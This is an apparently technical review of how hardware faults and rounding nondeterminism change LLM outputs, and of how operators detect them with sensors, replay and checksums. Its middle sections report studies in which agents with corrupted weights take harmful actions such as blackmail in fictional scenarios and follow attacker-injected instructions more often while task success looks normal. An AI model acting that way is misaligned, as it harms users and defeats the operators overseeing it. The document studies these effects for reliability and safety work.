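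Longer tasks can lower the error rate that a model tolerates. *CREATE* tested an agent that plays Minecraft, in which a language model with 8 billion weights writes a plan and a smaller network carries it out step by step. The agent's success rate collapsed when the planner's bit error rate reached about two in a hundred million, which for a model of that size is roughly one wrong bit every one or two tokens. The smaller network could tolerate about one in ten thousand. It makes a new decision at every step and can correct a mistake, whereas one bad plan can misdirect hundreds of steps.

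#### Wrong reasoning or gibberish

Models tolerate much lower error rates when the faults are in stored weights. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random weight bits in models with 1 to 8 billion weights and sorted the bad answers by type. At low error rates, most bad answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. At higher rates, models mixed languages or stopped early, and as the rate rose further they produced strings of meaningless tokens. On programming tasks, every corrupted answer was meaningless once the rate exceeded one in a billion.

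At an error rate of one bit in a billion, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights (112 billion bits) would have about 112 wrong bits, and around seven of those would be the highest exponent bit of a weight. This is a severe test, and it isn't comparable with *ReaLM*'s, in which the errors affected integer results and the weights stayed intact.

At the lowest rates, by contrast, flips are too rare. At one in a trillion, the same model would have a flipped bit in only about one trial in nine, so many of the answers that Wen and colleagues classify as logical corruption at that rate may be ordinary mistakes that small models make on hard competition problems. The finding that heavy corruption produces gibberish is solid, but the claim that a few flips mainly cause subtle reasoning errors needs a comparison with each model's mistakes on hardware without faults.

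The median defective chip at Google had an error rate far below all of these limits, but the worst of Amazon's servers made errors far more often than the output projection can tolerate.

### When every request meets the same fault

A transient fault, such as a bit flipped by radiation, happens once and affects one answer. It lowers the average score by the points lost per error times the number of errors per answer. Even if each error lowered the score by 5 points, as in the worst case in Huang and colleagues' table, a chip that made one error per thousand answers would lower the average by only 0.005 points.

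A worn circuit path stays on the same chip, and every request to that replica has to use it. Even if the path fails only under certain conditions, it can fail again at every token. If it changes one token in a thousand, about 63 percent of thousand-token answers will contain at least one change. *LLM-PRISM* notes that training that tolerates occasional errors may not tolerate recurring ones.

Huang and colleagues found a mild version of this difference. On HumanEval, a fault while the model was reading the prompt lowered the score by 2.3 points if it changed one result once, and by 4.2 points if it left a weight wrong for the rest of the answer. Their memory faults lasted for only one answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about a fault that lasts for months.

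A check that catches transient faults can also miss persistent ones. Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token twice and comparing the results. This caught 82 percent of the faults that reduced accuracy, and the first token took 3.4 percent longer. But if a worn circuit path fails whenever it receives certain numbers, both attempts could produce the same wrong token.

An average over many faults is a poor guide to how any one replica with a lasting fault will behave. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials in which random bits flipped in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a very small model, at a rate of three in ten thousand. The model stayed close to normal in most trials, but the paper classes 26 of them, or 5.2 percent, as catastrophic failures. If each trial were a separate replica, most users would notice nothing, and about one in nineteen would get a model that could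 barely predict text. An operator would soon find replicas that bad, but replicas that still write well and behave differently would be harder to detect.

### Agents with one corrupted weight

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested for such changes in agents, which are language models that use software tools over several steps. They ran 218 tasks for a total of 6,814 runs, more than 2,400 without a fault and more than 4,300 with one. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits of one randomly chosen weight, which stayed wrong until the run ended. The three models, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B, have 27 to 30 billion weights each.

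The tasks came from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, the model writes commands for smart-home devices. AgentDojo gives the model office-style tasks with tools and tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data the model reads. Agentic Misalignment places the model in fictional situations where it could choose a harmful action, such as blackmail.

The most visible failure was the token storm, Rubey and colleagues' term for a model repeating one token until it reaches its output limit. Storms occurred in 11.3 percent of faulty AgentDojo runs with Qwen3.6, 4.8 percent with Granite and 1.3 percent with Qwen3.8. No agent recovered from one, because a storm contains no action and the benchmark therefore ends the run.

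Agents sometimes recovered from a malformed tool call by noticing that nothing had changed or by rereading the tool's instructions. The two Qwen models still completed the task in about a quarter of such cases, and Granite in 3.3 percent. With faults, Qwen3.8's rate of malformed calls was 61.4 percent, but the study gives no rate for fault-free runs. Faults probably caused few of those calls, because the model succeeded at its tasks more often with faults than without.

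Faults also made agents produce longer output. For Qwen3.6 on HomeBench, the average output grew by 51.3 percent while accuracy fell from 75.6 to 71.4 percent. Across all three benchmarks, the average output grew by 38 percent, and runs with storms accounted for 96 percent of the extra tokens. An unexplained rise in output length could therefore alert an operator to this kind of fault.

Most of the flips probably had almost no effect. If the weights were in BF16, the usual format, a random pair of bits includes the highest exponent bit one time in eight. Flipping any other single bit of a typical weight, such as 0.01, makes it at most 16 times larger, which is a very small change in a model with 27 billion weights. Comparing averages therefore mostly compares the model with an almost identical copy of itself.

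Some runs went wrong without any such sign. Rubey and colleagues give examples where the agent wrote fluently and called its tools correctly but misread a number, changed a transaction without reason, or escalated a problem to the wrong person. They do not report how often this happened, or how often the same models make such mistakes when there is no fault.

### Whether random faults weaken safety behaviour

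Training a model to refuse harmful requests might produce shallow refusal behaviour that is easier to damage than the model's general abilities. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) suggests that even generic disturbances, including hardware faults, may weaken this behaviour. Rubey and colleagues' results allow a more direct test of this.

| Measure (%), without → with random faults | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Granite4.1-30B |
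|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 56.0 → 52.3 | 51.0 → 57.0 | 32.0 → 28.4 |
| Prompt injections that succeeded | 32.7 → 32.5 | 2.6 → 3.0 | 51.3 → 49.7 |
| Harmful actions | 33.3 → 42.2 | 5.6 → 3.4 | 5.6 → 4.5 |
| Harmful behaviour, judged by a classifier | 38.9 → 46.7 | 11.1 → 6.7 | 5.6 → 4.5 |

The average success of prompt injections barely changed. Rubey and colleagues compared only pairs of runs in which the agent read the hidden instructions and completed its own task, so that storms and crashes could not make the agent look safer.

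#### The rise in harmful actions

Harmful actions by Qwen3.6 rose by 8.9 percentage points, which would be serious if the increase were real. The study does not report the number of runs behind this figure, but it may have been 54 without faults and 90 with them. Those totals would come from nine fault-free and 15 faulty runs on each of six scenarios, which matches the reported number of runs per task. They also fit the percentages, since all six fault-free rates for harmful behaviour are multiples of one eighteenth and the rates with faults fit totals of about 90 runs.

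With those totals, Qwen3.6 took harmful actions in 18 of 54 fault-free runs and 38 of 90 faulty ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of 25. If faults had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large in more than a quarter of such experiments. If there were only 18 fault-free runs in total, the evidence would be even weaker. A comparison within each scenario might be more sensitive, but the study does not report the counts needed for one.

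The declines in the other two models are no more informative. On the same assumption, Qwen3.8 took three harmful actions with faults and three without, and its rate fell only because there were more runs with faults. Granite took three without faults and four with them. Across all three models, the rate was 14.8 percent without faults and 16.8 percent with them.

Qwen3.8's task completion rate was 6 percentage points higher with corrupted weights than without. Random damage is very unlikely to have made it a better agent, so this difference is probably noise too. Rubey and colleagues call for stronger statistics "to distinguish fault-induced behavioral changes from inherent execution variability". Detecting a shift of a few points would take many more runs.

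#### The fault they replayed

Rubey and colleagues also picked one fault that had caused a prompt injection to succeed and ran Qwen3.6 with that fault on all the AgentDojo cases. Attack success rose from 31 to 43 percent, while task success changed little, from 56 to 58 percent. In the cases set in Slack, attack success rose from 57 to 92 percent.

This is the study's most worrying result, because an operator who watched only task success would have seen nothing wrong. Because of how they chose the fault, the result can't show how common such faults are. The choice does less to explain the rise itself, since they found the fault through only one of the replayed cases and the others were a fresh test. The Slack figure deserves more caution because it covers only one of several groups of cases, presumably the one with the largest change.

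The number of cases is again missing, but it seems to be about 100 because the percentages are whole numbers. If so, and if the two sets of runs are independent, a gap of 12 points would arise by chance about one time in thirteen. Repeating both conditions several times would show whether the fault caused the increase, and replaying a few dozen randomly chosen faults would show how often faults have this effect.

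The flat average does not rule out such faults. If one fault in twenty raised attack success by 12 points and the rest did nothing, the average would rise by only 0.6 points, which is smaller than some of the differences in the table. In a fleet where 0.2 percent of replicas had a faulty GPU, as estimated from ByteDance's records, the fleet's average would rise by only 0.024 points even if every fault raised attack success by 12 points for the users of the affected replica.

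### What carries over to worn logic

Rubey and colleagues simulated memory faults, and worn arithmetic circuits would behave differently in several ways. They flipped two bits because error-correcting codes repair a single wrong bit. Many of these codes also detect two wrong bits, so a real GPU might well have reported the error, whereas a wrong sum usually goes unreported.

A corrupted weight is a fixed change to the model, so researchers can save, replay and test it, as Rubey and colleagues did. But a worn circuit path may fail only intermittently, so the same prompt could produce a normal answer at one time and a wrong one later. The effect of a late signal also depends on the previous calculation, which on a busy server may belong to another user's request, so repeating the prompt alone might never reproduce the error.

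The two faults also differ in how many multiplications they can affect. A corrupted weight affects one multiplication per token. If a model with 27 billion weights ran on eight chips, each with a single 128-by-128 grid, every unit in the grid would multiply by about 200,000 different weights in one pass through the model. A unit with a late signal therefore has far more chances to cause an error, although very few of its multiplications may actually go wrong. Its errors would also tend to be in the high bits, whereas most random bit flips in a weight are harmless.

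The findings about the model's own structure should carry over better. Whatever the cause, a huge value distorts normalization and a wrong first token spoils a multiple-choice answer. These experiments did not test whether a late signal can make an agent more obedient to an attacker without harming its ordinary work. A direct test could apply the per-bit timing-error rates calculated in *CREATE* to one unit on one of a replica's chips, then run the AgentDojo cases on that replica.

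## How much outputs vary on healthy hardware

Two healthy servers can give different answers to the same prompt, even with the same weights and at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The usual cause is a difference in rounding. This variation would often hide a small effect of wear.

### Why the order of additions matters

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so a chip rounds as it adds, and the total can depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is 1.0078125, and anything less than halfway there rounds down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds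 down to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. Both totals are correct BF16 arithmetic. In the 32-bit format, FP32, the two orders give the same result.

A matrix multiplication adds thousands of products for each number it outputs. The GPU program that does this, called a kernel, may add them all in one place or split them into groups and then combine the partial sums. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that how a kernel splits the work depends on the size of the input. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, so the order of additions for one request can depend on how many others arrive at the same time.

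Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a GPU gives identical bits when it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data, although people often blame varying outputs on the unpredictable timing of parallel processors. Outputs vary because the load on the server is unpredictable and can change the order of arithmetic operations. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes other factors that can change this order, such as how much of a prompt the server has already processed and stored.

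Outputs can vary with the number of chips because each chip calculates part of a sum and the chips then add their parts together. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more on four GPUs than on two. Outputs can also vary with the chip model. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The search found the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. The matrix units of different GPU generations also round their internal sums differently.

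Transistor wear doesn't change a chip's outputs while the chip still has timing slack, so an old H100 and a new one running the same kernel on the same input should return the same bits.

### How often the text changes

Rounding changes a token only when the two best candidates are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the two candidates' log probabilities. The gap was below 0.1 for about 1 percent of tokens, where the best candidate was at most about 10 percent more probable than the runner-up. Switching GPU models changed the gap by a median of 0.063.

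These figures give a rough rate. The share of tokens with a gap below a small value x is about ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17, and only half of the changes favour the runner-up. With ρ = 0.1 and a typical change of 0.063, the chance of a different token is ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or about 0.3 percent. An answer of L tokens then has a chance of

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^L$$

of changing somewhere, which is about 60 percent for 300 tokens and 95 percent for 1,000.

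The table shows what Cooper and colleagues measured on GSM8K at temperature zero.

| Model | Same GPU model, different batches | Three different GPU models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 19.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.0% | 70.8% |

The second column gives the share of paired runs that produced different text. The third gives the share of problems on which any two of the three GPU models disagreed, which makes the contrast between the columns look somewhat larger than it is. Across four benchmarks, GPU models disagreed on 31 to 100 percent of problems.

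Once two outputs differ by one token, the model continues each from different text. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

### How far scores move

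Scores vary much less than the text. Xin and colleagues gave two models the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, sending them eight at a time, 64 at a time and all at once. The text from Qwen3-30B-A3B changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33, and its accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16, with accuracy between 94.6 and 94.9 percent.

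Variation can look worse on small tests. Across the 12 combinations of GPU model, number of GPUs and batch size that Yuan and colleagues tried, one reasoning model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The percentage of heads in 30 coin flips varies just as much. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1 point.

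Yuan and colleagues also sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem at a higher temperature and averaged the results. Across six combinations of batch size and number of GPUs, the standard deviation of these averages was between 0.2 and 0.9 points for the four models tested, which is small enough for chance alone to explain. These settings changed which answers were correct, but there is little sign that they made any model better or worse.

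Agents vary more because a small early difference can lead them to a different strategy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of coding agents in each of 12 configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature zero, one agent's score ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent, although some of that variation may have come from the agent's tools rather than from rounding.

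Safety behaviour can change too. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared how three small models responded to the same prompts in different batches. An automatic scorer flagged 63 possible changes, and Kadadekar kept 17 after checking them by hand, about 0.16 percent of all cases. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from 0 to 2.39 percent. These rates are low but not negligible for an evaluator measuring rare behaviours.

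For ordinary evaluations, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends comparing task outcomes under paired conditions and requiring identical text only when an audit or product needs it.

### What identical answers cost

A batch-invariant kernel gives a request the same result regardless of which other requests are in its batch. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 answers about Feynman with such kernels, and all were identical. When Kadadekar reran 55 flagged prompts, 22 changed category with standard kernels and none with batch-invariant ones.

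Estimates of how much deterministic generation slows a server vary widely. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes. Their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, because it keeps the fast kernels and makes the choice among them independent of the batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead of its batch-invariant text-generation kernels as negligible.

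These methods don't make different chip models produce identical results. Cooper and colleagues got identical matrix multiplication results on three GPU models, but only by not using the matrix units that provide most of a modern GPU's speed.

### Worse answers from unchanged weights

In August and September 2025, some Claude users received worse answers although the weights had not changed. Anthropic traced the problem to three software faults.

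| Fault | Period | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers configured for very long prompts | 5 August to 4 September, later on some platforms | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August to 2 September | Three models, no share given |
| Compiler bug in the selection of likely tokens | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, no share given |

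The compiler bug began with a rounding problem. The TPUs calculated token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler carried out some steps in 32-bit format. As a result, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was dropped. Anthropic had worked around this since December 2024. Removing the workaround in August 2025 exposed a separate bug that sometimes made a fast method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.

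This bug appeared only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were enabled. Errors from a worn circuit path could be just as hard to reproduce.

Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which could hide a fault. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong server, a 500-task evaluation includes about four of them. Even if all four answers changed from right to wrong, the score would fall by 0.8 points, far less than the variation between Bjarnason and colleagues' identical runs. If 16 percent of requests went to the wrong server and one in ten of those answers became wrong, the score would still fall by only 1.6 points.

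The investigation was also slow because the faults overlapped, their symptoms differed across platforms, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations. Anthropic has since said it will run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

The average share of bad requests also understated the effect on individual users. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had much worse service than others. A replica with a faulty chip could affect users just as unequally.

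### Could a slower chip change the batches?

Wear might also change a model's text without causing arithmetic errors. A chip that raises its voltage to offset wear uses more power and may have to lower its clock speed to stay within its power or temperature limit. Requests would then take longer, more of them would be in progress at once, and the larger batches could change the order of additions. This is an inference, and none of the studies discussed here measures it in worn chips. Xin and colleagues do note that faster kernels may change how arriving requests form batches.

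Suppose a replica receives ten requests a second and each takes five seconds, so 50 are in progress at a time. If wear makes every request 5 percent slower, that number rises to between 52 and 53. The increase may not change the arithmetic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical rounding statistics in one small model, which suggests that the software added the numbers in the same way for all three.

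Even if the extra requests triggered a different kernel, the server would probably already use that kernel at busy times. Xin and colleagues changed the load much more, and accuracy moved by at most 0.3 points, so the effect of a slightly slower chip should be well within ordinary variation. Deterministic kernels should remove the effect entirely. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that outputs stayed identical when background work disturbed the timing on its GPUs.

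A slower chip could lower an agent's score more directly, without changing any calculation, because the agent might reach its time limit before finishing its task.

### Variation that averages out and faults that don't

Rounding differences are repeatable, so a server running the same kernel on the same batch resolves a near tie between tokens the same way every time. These differences have little effect on an average score because, across prompts, they usually correct about as many answers as they make wrong.

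Suppose a change in hardware or software alters the score on each of n prompts by an average of b, with a standard deviation of s. The measured change in the average score is then

$$b \pm \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For ordinary rounding, b is close to zero. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 2.5 percent of answers changed, so s is about 0.16 if changes in either direction are equally likely. With 1,319 prompts, the score would typically move by about 0.4 points, and using 100 times as many prompts would reduce that to 0.04.

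For a worn circuit path, b may be well below zero, because a large error in a high bit is more likely to make a correct calculation wrong than to correct a wrong one. If a fault changed the same 2.5 percent of answers, all from right to wrong, the score would fall by 2.5 points however many prompts the evaluator used. Repeating the test on the same chip would only measure the lower score more precisely.

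Ordinary variation can also favour one direction, especially for rare behaviours. In Kadadekar's comparison of 15 models, 159 responses changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. In a separate test of mixed batches, 28 of 31 changes were in the unsafe direction, although Kadadekar could confirm in only 22 percent of cases that requests had run together. A consistent shift in refusals is therefore weak evidence of a hardware fault unless the tests being compared used the same kernels, batches and chip model.

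The most suggestive report from a production service is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports that engineers investigating complaints about the coding agent Codex ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slight performance issues on some of the older machines, which they removed. OpenAI does not attribute the issues to wear. Older machines often use an earlier chip model that runs different kernels, so a new chip of that model might have scored just as badly.

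## Testing whether an evaluation still holds

When a model scores slightly lower on an old machine, the cause could be wear, a different kernel or chance, and rerunning the evaluation will rarely show which. Hardware tests are better at identifying the cause. A sensor can also show that a chip is slowing years before its first wrong result, while an evaluation can detect wear only after wrong results have changed the model's behaviour.

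### Measuring the remaining margin

A common aging sensor is the ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters. The signal in the loop never settles, so the output keeps switching, and it switches faster when the gates are faster. In a technical report on vehicle electronics, the international standards body ISO (2023) describes an "odometer" for processors that compares two rings, one under normal conditions and one under stress. If the normal ring runs at 1,000 megahertz and the stressed one at 990, stress has slowed the gates by about 1 percent.

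Other sensors estimate the threshold shift directly. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* lists one that tracks the current needed to write to a memory cell and measures BTI to within 1.25 millivolts. That is a fortieth of the 50-millivolt shift often assumed over ten years, so precision is not the main difficulty. According to the review, manufacturing differences between chips affect these sensors, which is a good reason to record each sensor's reading at time zero.

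Designers sometimes add a canary circuit, a copy of a critical path that should fail timing slightly before the original. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability* argues that a copy cannot track the real path's timing margin, and that monitors should measure millions of real paths. The article promotes proteanTecs, a company that sells such monitors, and gives no figures for how many corruptions they prevent or miss. But its objection to copies is sound, because the weakest path differs from chip to chip.

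An operator who controls the supply voltage can measure the margin without special sensors. They run a test program, lower the voltage in small steps and note the lowest voltage at which every result is still correct. ISO cites 2008 work by a reliability expert at AMD, who noted that monitoring this voltage can reveal intermittent faults. Suppose a chip runs at 0.90 volts and works down to 0.80 volts when new, but only down to 0.85 three years later. It has lost half its margin, even though it has made no errors in service. This minimum voltage also rose in Intel's failing desktop processors.

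Margin tests work well for detecting ordinary wear, which slows the whole chip. They are less reliable for detecting a growing defect in a single wire, because the wire may lie on a path that no sensor or test program covers.

### Calculations with known answers

The usual check on a GPU in service is a diagnostic suite, which runs calculations with known answers while the GPU is offline. A failure is strong evidence of a fault, but faulty GPUs often pass. A clean pass of a standard NVIDIA diagnostic does not rule out silent corruption, according to Kambli's *How-To Detect Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Training Jobs*, a guide for customers of the cloud company Crusoe. Zheng and colleagues compared several offline tests, which caught between 20 and 37.5 percent of faulty GPUs. The best test searched for inputs likely to expose a fault.

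Suppose 0.1 percent of GPUs are faulty and the diagnostic finds 30 percent of the faulty ones. A GPU that passes still has about a 0.07 percent chance of being faulty. If the diagnostic found 90 percent of faulty GPUs, that chance would be about 0.01 percent.

Running the same diagnostic for longer helps only if its inputs can trigger the fault. The diagnostic also does not reproduce the temperatures and voltage dips of the GPU's normal work. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a fixed-length stress test is not a reliable way to decide whether a GPU is fit for service.

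### Replaying real work on a second chip

Operators can test a chip with inputs it has already processed, so they don't have to guess which inputs would reveal a fault. They save an input, run it again on another chip of the same model with the same software, and compare every bit of the output. They use a second chip because a circuit that always gets a particular sum wrong would give the same wrong result twice. Healthy chips produce identical outputs if they add the numbers in the same order, so any difference indicates a fault. If the outputs differ, running the input on a third chip can show which one is wrong.

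Zheng and colleagues built a diagnostic system, SDCHunter, on this principle. When a training job behaves abnormally, SDCHunter splits the GPUs into halves and gives both the same data. It compares short fingerprints of the numbers that GPUs pass to each other, which narrows the search to one group. It then compares that group, layer by layer, with a healthy group until it finds the first wrong number. SDCHunter has identified 40 faulty GPUs at ByteDance.

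In a test, SDCHunter detected 91 percent of artificial faults. It also detected every confirmed faulty GPU in the production comparison, but the comparison could not count faulty GPUs that every method had missed, so this result may overstate SDCHunter's detection rate.

More detailed comparison takes much longer. Taking fingerprints only where GPUs communicate added 4.3 percent to the running time, while taking them after every kernel added 684 percent. Running a smaller version of the job to save money does not work well. Zheng and colleagues found that changing the number of GPUs altered the training loss more than a faulty GPU did.

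The operator of a served model would need to record which requests ran together and repeat the whole batch on a matching replica. Software that makes results independent of the batch would simplify this. Exact comparison is an established method for debugging training, and *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to production jobs at ByteDance.

A large gap in replay is that it misses software errors that produce the same wrong output on both chips. It could have missed the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025 whenever both TPUs ran the same faulty program under the same conditions.

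#### How many replays are enough

If a fault appears with probability p in each replay, the chance of missing it in n replays is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

A fault that appears with probability p in each replay has about a 5 percent chance of going undetected after 3/p replays. Zheng and colleagues confirmed faults as rare as about one in 10⁸ replays, and a 95 percent chance of catching one that rare requires about 3 × 10⁸ replays. If each replay is a single matrix multiplication that takes 100 microseconds, the test takes a little over eight hours. If each is a full pass through a language model that takes 10 milliseconds, the test takes about 35 days.

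Few operators would take a GPU out of service for 35 days to find such a fault, and they may not need to. A thousand-token answer takes a thousand passes, so a fault that appears once in 10⁸ passes would affect only one answer in 100,000. Operators would do better to choose an acceptable error rate first. To show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 contains a wrong result, the operator must show that the error rate is below one in a million passes. Three million matching passes would establish that with 95 percent confidence and take just over eight hours. This assumes that the replayed requests resemble the real ones, so the operator should draw them from current traffic.

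A fixed set of test prompts is a poor way to check whether an evaluation still holds. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes an earlier method that sends one fixed input through a model and compares the final numbers with a stored reference. The paper notes that this method misses some low-impact bit flips and that the input may not use every neuron or weight. The paper's own method compares a suspect model with a clean copy block by block to locate corrupted weights. A late signal in a multiplier would leave the weights intact, so comparing weights would not reveal the fault, but comparing the blocks' outputs could still show where the error began.

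### Checking a multiplication by its sums

Replay doubles the work, which limits it to a sample of requests. A checksum costs much less and can cover every matrix multiplication. As an example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. A quicker way to get these totals is to multiply A by the row sums of B, which are 11 and 15. This gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a late signal flips one bit and turns the 50 in AB into 34, the second row adds up to 77 instead of 93.

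The same check works for columns. The second column should add up to 72 but adds up to 56, so the wrong entry is in the second row and second column and is 16 too small. The chip could then correct the entry. A row check alone would miss two errors in the same row that cancel each other.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications and additions, while the row check takes about 3n². For n = 4,096, the check adds less than 0.1 percent to the arithmetic, but it adds more than that to the running time because it also has to move data.

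In text generation, a server may multiply only a few rows of inputs by a large weight matrix, so summing the weights each time would be a large part of the work. A served model's weights are fixed, so the operator can calculate their sums once and store them. If a healthy chip calculates those sums, the check also detects weights that have since been corrupted in memory.

#### How rounding blurs the check

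With 8-bit integers and 32-bit totals, the two sums agree exactly on a healthy chip, so any mismatch indicates a fault. In floating-point arithmetic, healthy chips produce mismatches too. BF16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers, and an entry of 300.6 becomes 300. Rounding changes each entry in that range by up to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.58. Across a row of 4,096 such entries, the typical discrepancy is 0.58 × √4,096, or about 37, so the check will almost certainly miss an error of 10 in a single entry.

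The operator therefore has to ignore small mismatches, but it is hard to decide how small they must be. The classical rule multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the format's rounding unit, and it is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms, the result is about 0.0005 in the 32-bit format and about 32 in BF16 (Khosla, 2026, *Calibrating the Checksum*), so the rule provides no usable threshold for BF16.

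Khosla instead set a threshold from measurements. He ran 20,000 multiplications on one healthy GPU, a Tesla T4, recorded about 80 million row mismatches, and extrapolated to a threshold that a healthy chip should exceed only once in a million multiplications. He then flipped one bit in the result of a completed multiplication and checked whether the mismatch exceeded the threshold, repeating this test 200 times for each group of bits.

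| Flipped bit | Detected |
|---|---|
| Upper half of the exponent | 83% |
| Lower half of the exponent | 69% |
| Sign | 78% |
| Upper fraction bits | 5% |
| Lowest three fraction bits | 0% |

Before collecting any data, Khosla set a target of detecting 90 percent of flips in exponent bits, but the detector caught an average of 76 percent. Many of the flips it missed probably changed a small entry or made an entry smaller, since such errors barely affect a sum of 4,096 numbers.

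The zero in the last row is less of a concern because flipping one of those bits changed a number by at most about 3 percent, and language models usually tolerate errors of that size. Late signals also tend to affect the high bits. But the experiment covered only one GPU model and random matrices, so another chip needs its own threshold.

Khosla also found a mistake that other programmers could easily repeat. Some exponent flips produced a mismatch that was not a finite number, and the software's threshold comparison treated it as no error. As a result, the detector missed some of the most extreme faults until an audit found the problem.

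#### Adding before rounding

Matrix units usually add in the 32-bit format and round to BF16 only at the end. If the kernel calculates the checksum before rounding, it avoids most of the rounding noise. Lei and colleagues found that errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for checksums of rounded BF16 outputs to detect them at a similar rate. In production, every fault they confirmed by checksum was found using sums taken before rounding. Gao (2026) estimates in *V-ABFT* that checking before rounding can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller.

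This requires changing the kernel, which an operator may not be able to do if the vendor's software is closed. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) describes a way to check an unmodified multiplication after it finishes. The method checks at the precision of the 32-bit total and can locate several wrong entries.

Error checks have had mixed results on real faulty hardware. Khosla reports that Ma and colleagues tried a 32-bit checksum on 15 faulty servers and it raised no alarm on 14, apparently because the errors were small compared with the matrices. Three of those servers made no errors in their training tests, so some of the 14 may have had nothing to detect. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents, 12 by repeating calculations and checking for exact matches, and six through checksums and related warnings. These counts understate how well checksums detect errors, because the checksums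 covered only a sample of the multiplications.

Even a good threshold produces false alarms at the scale of a language model. LLaMA-2-7B multiplies by seven weight matrices in each of its 32 blocks, or 224 multiplications per pass. At one false alarm per million multiplications, a healthy replica would raise one about every 4,500 passes, or every 45 seconds if each pass takes 10 milliseconds.

An alarm should therefore trigger a replay rather than remove a GPU from service. Lei and colleagues save the row with the largest mismatch, repeat its calculation when the GPU is idle, and report a fault only if the results differ. Their whole system slowed training by 0.86 percent. It might slow inference more, because some of the checks reuse calculations that training already performs twice but inference performs only once.

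### Repeating the evaluation

None of these tests shows whether a fault changes what a model does. For that, the operator has to repeat the behavioural evaluation, which needs far more data. To compare two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, each arm of the comparison needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

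independent trials. The fault that Rubey and colleagues replayed raised the success rate of prompt injections from 31 to 43 percent. The table shows how many trials it would take to detect that change on a known replica and in a whole fleet, and to detect the doubling of a much rarer behaviour.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Trials per arm |
|---|---|---|
| One known replica, 31% against 43% | 12 | about 250 |
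| Fleet average, one replica in 1,000 faulty | 0.012 | about 230 million |
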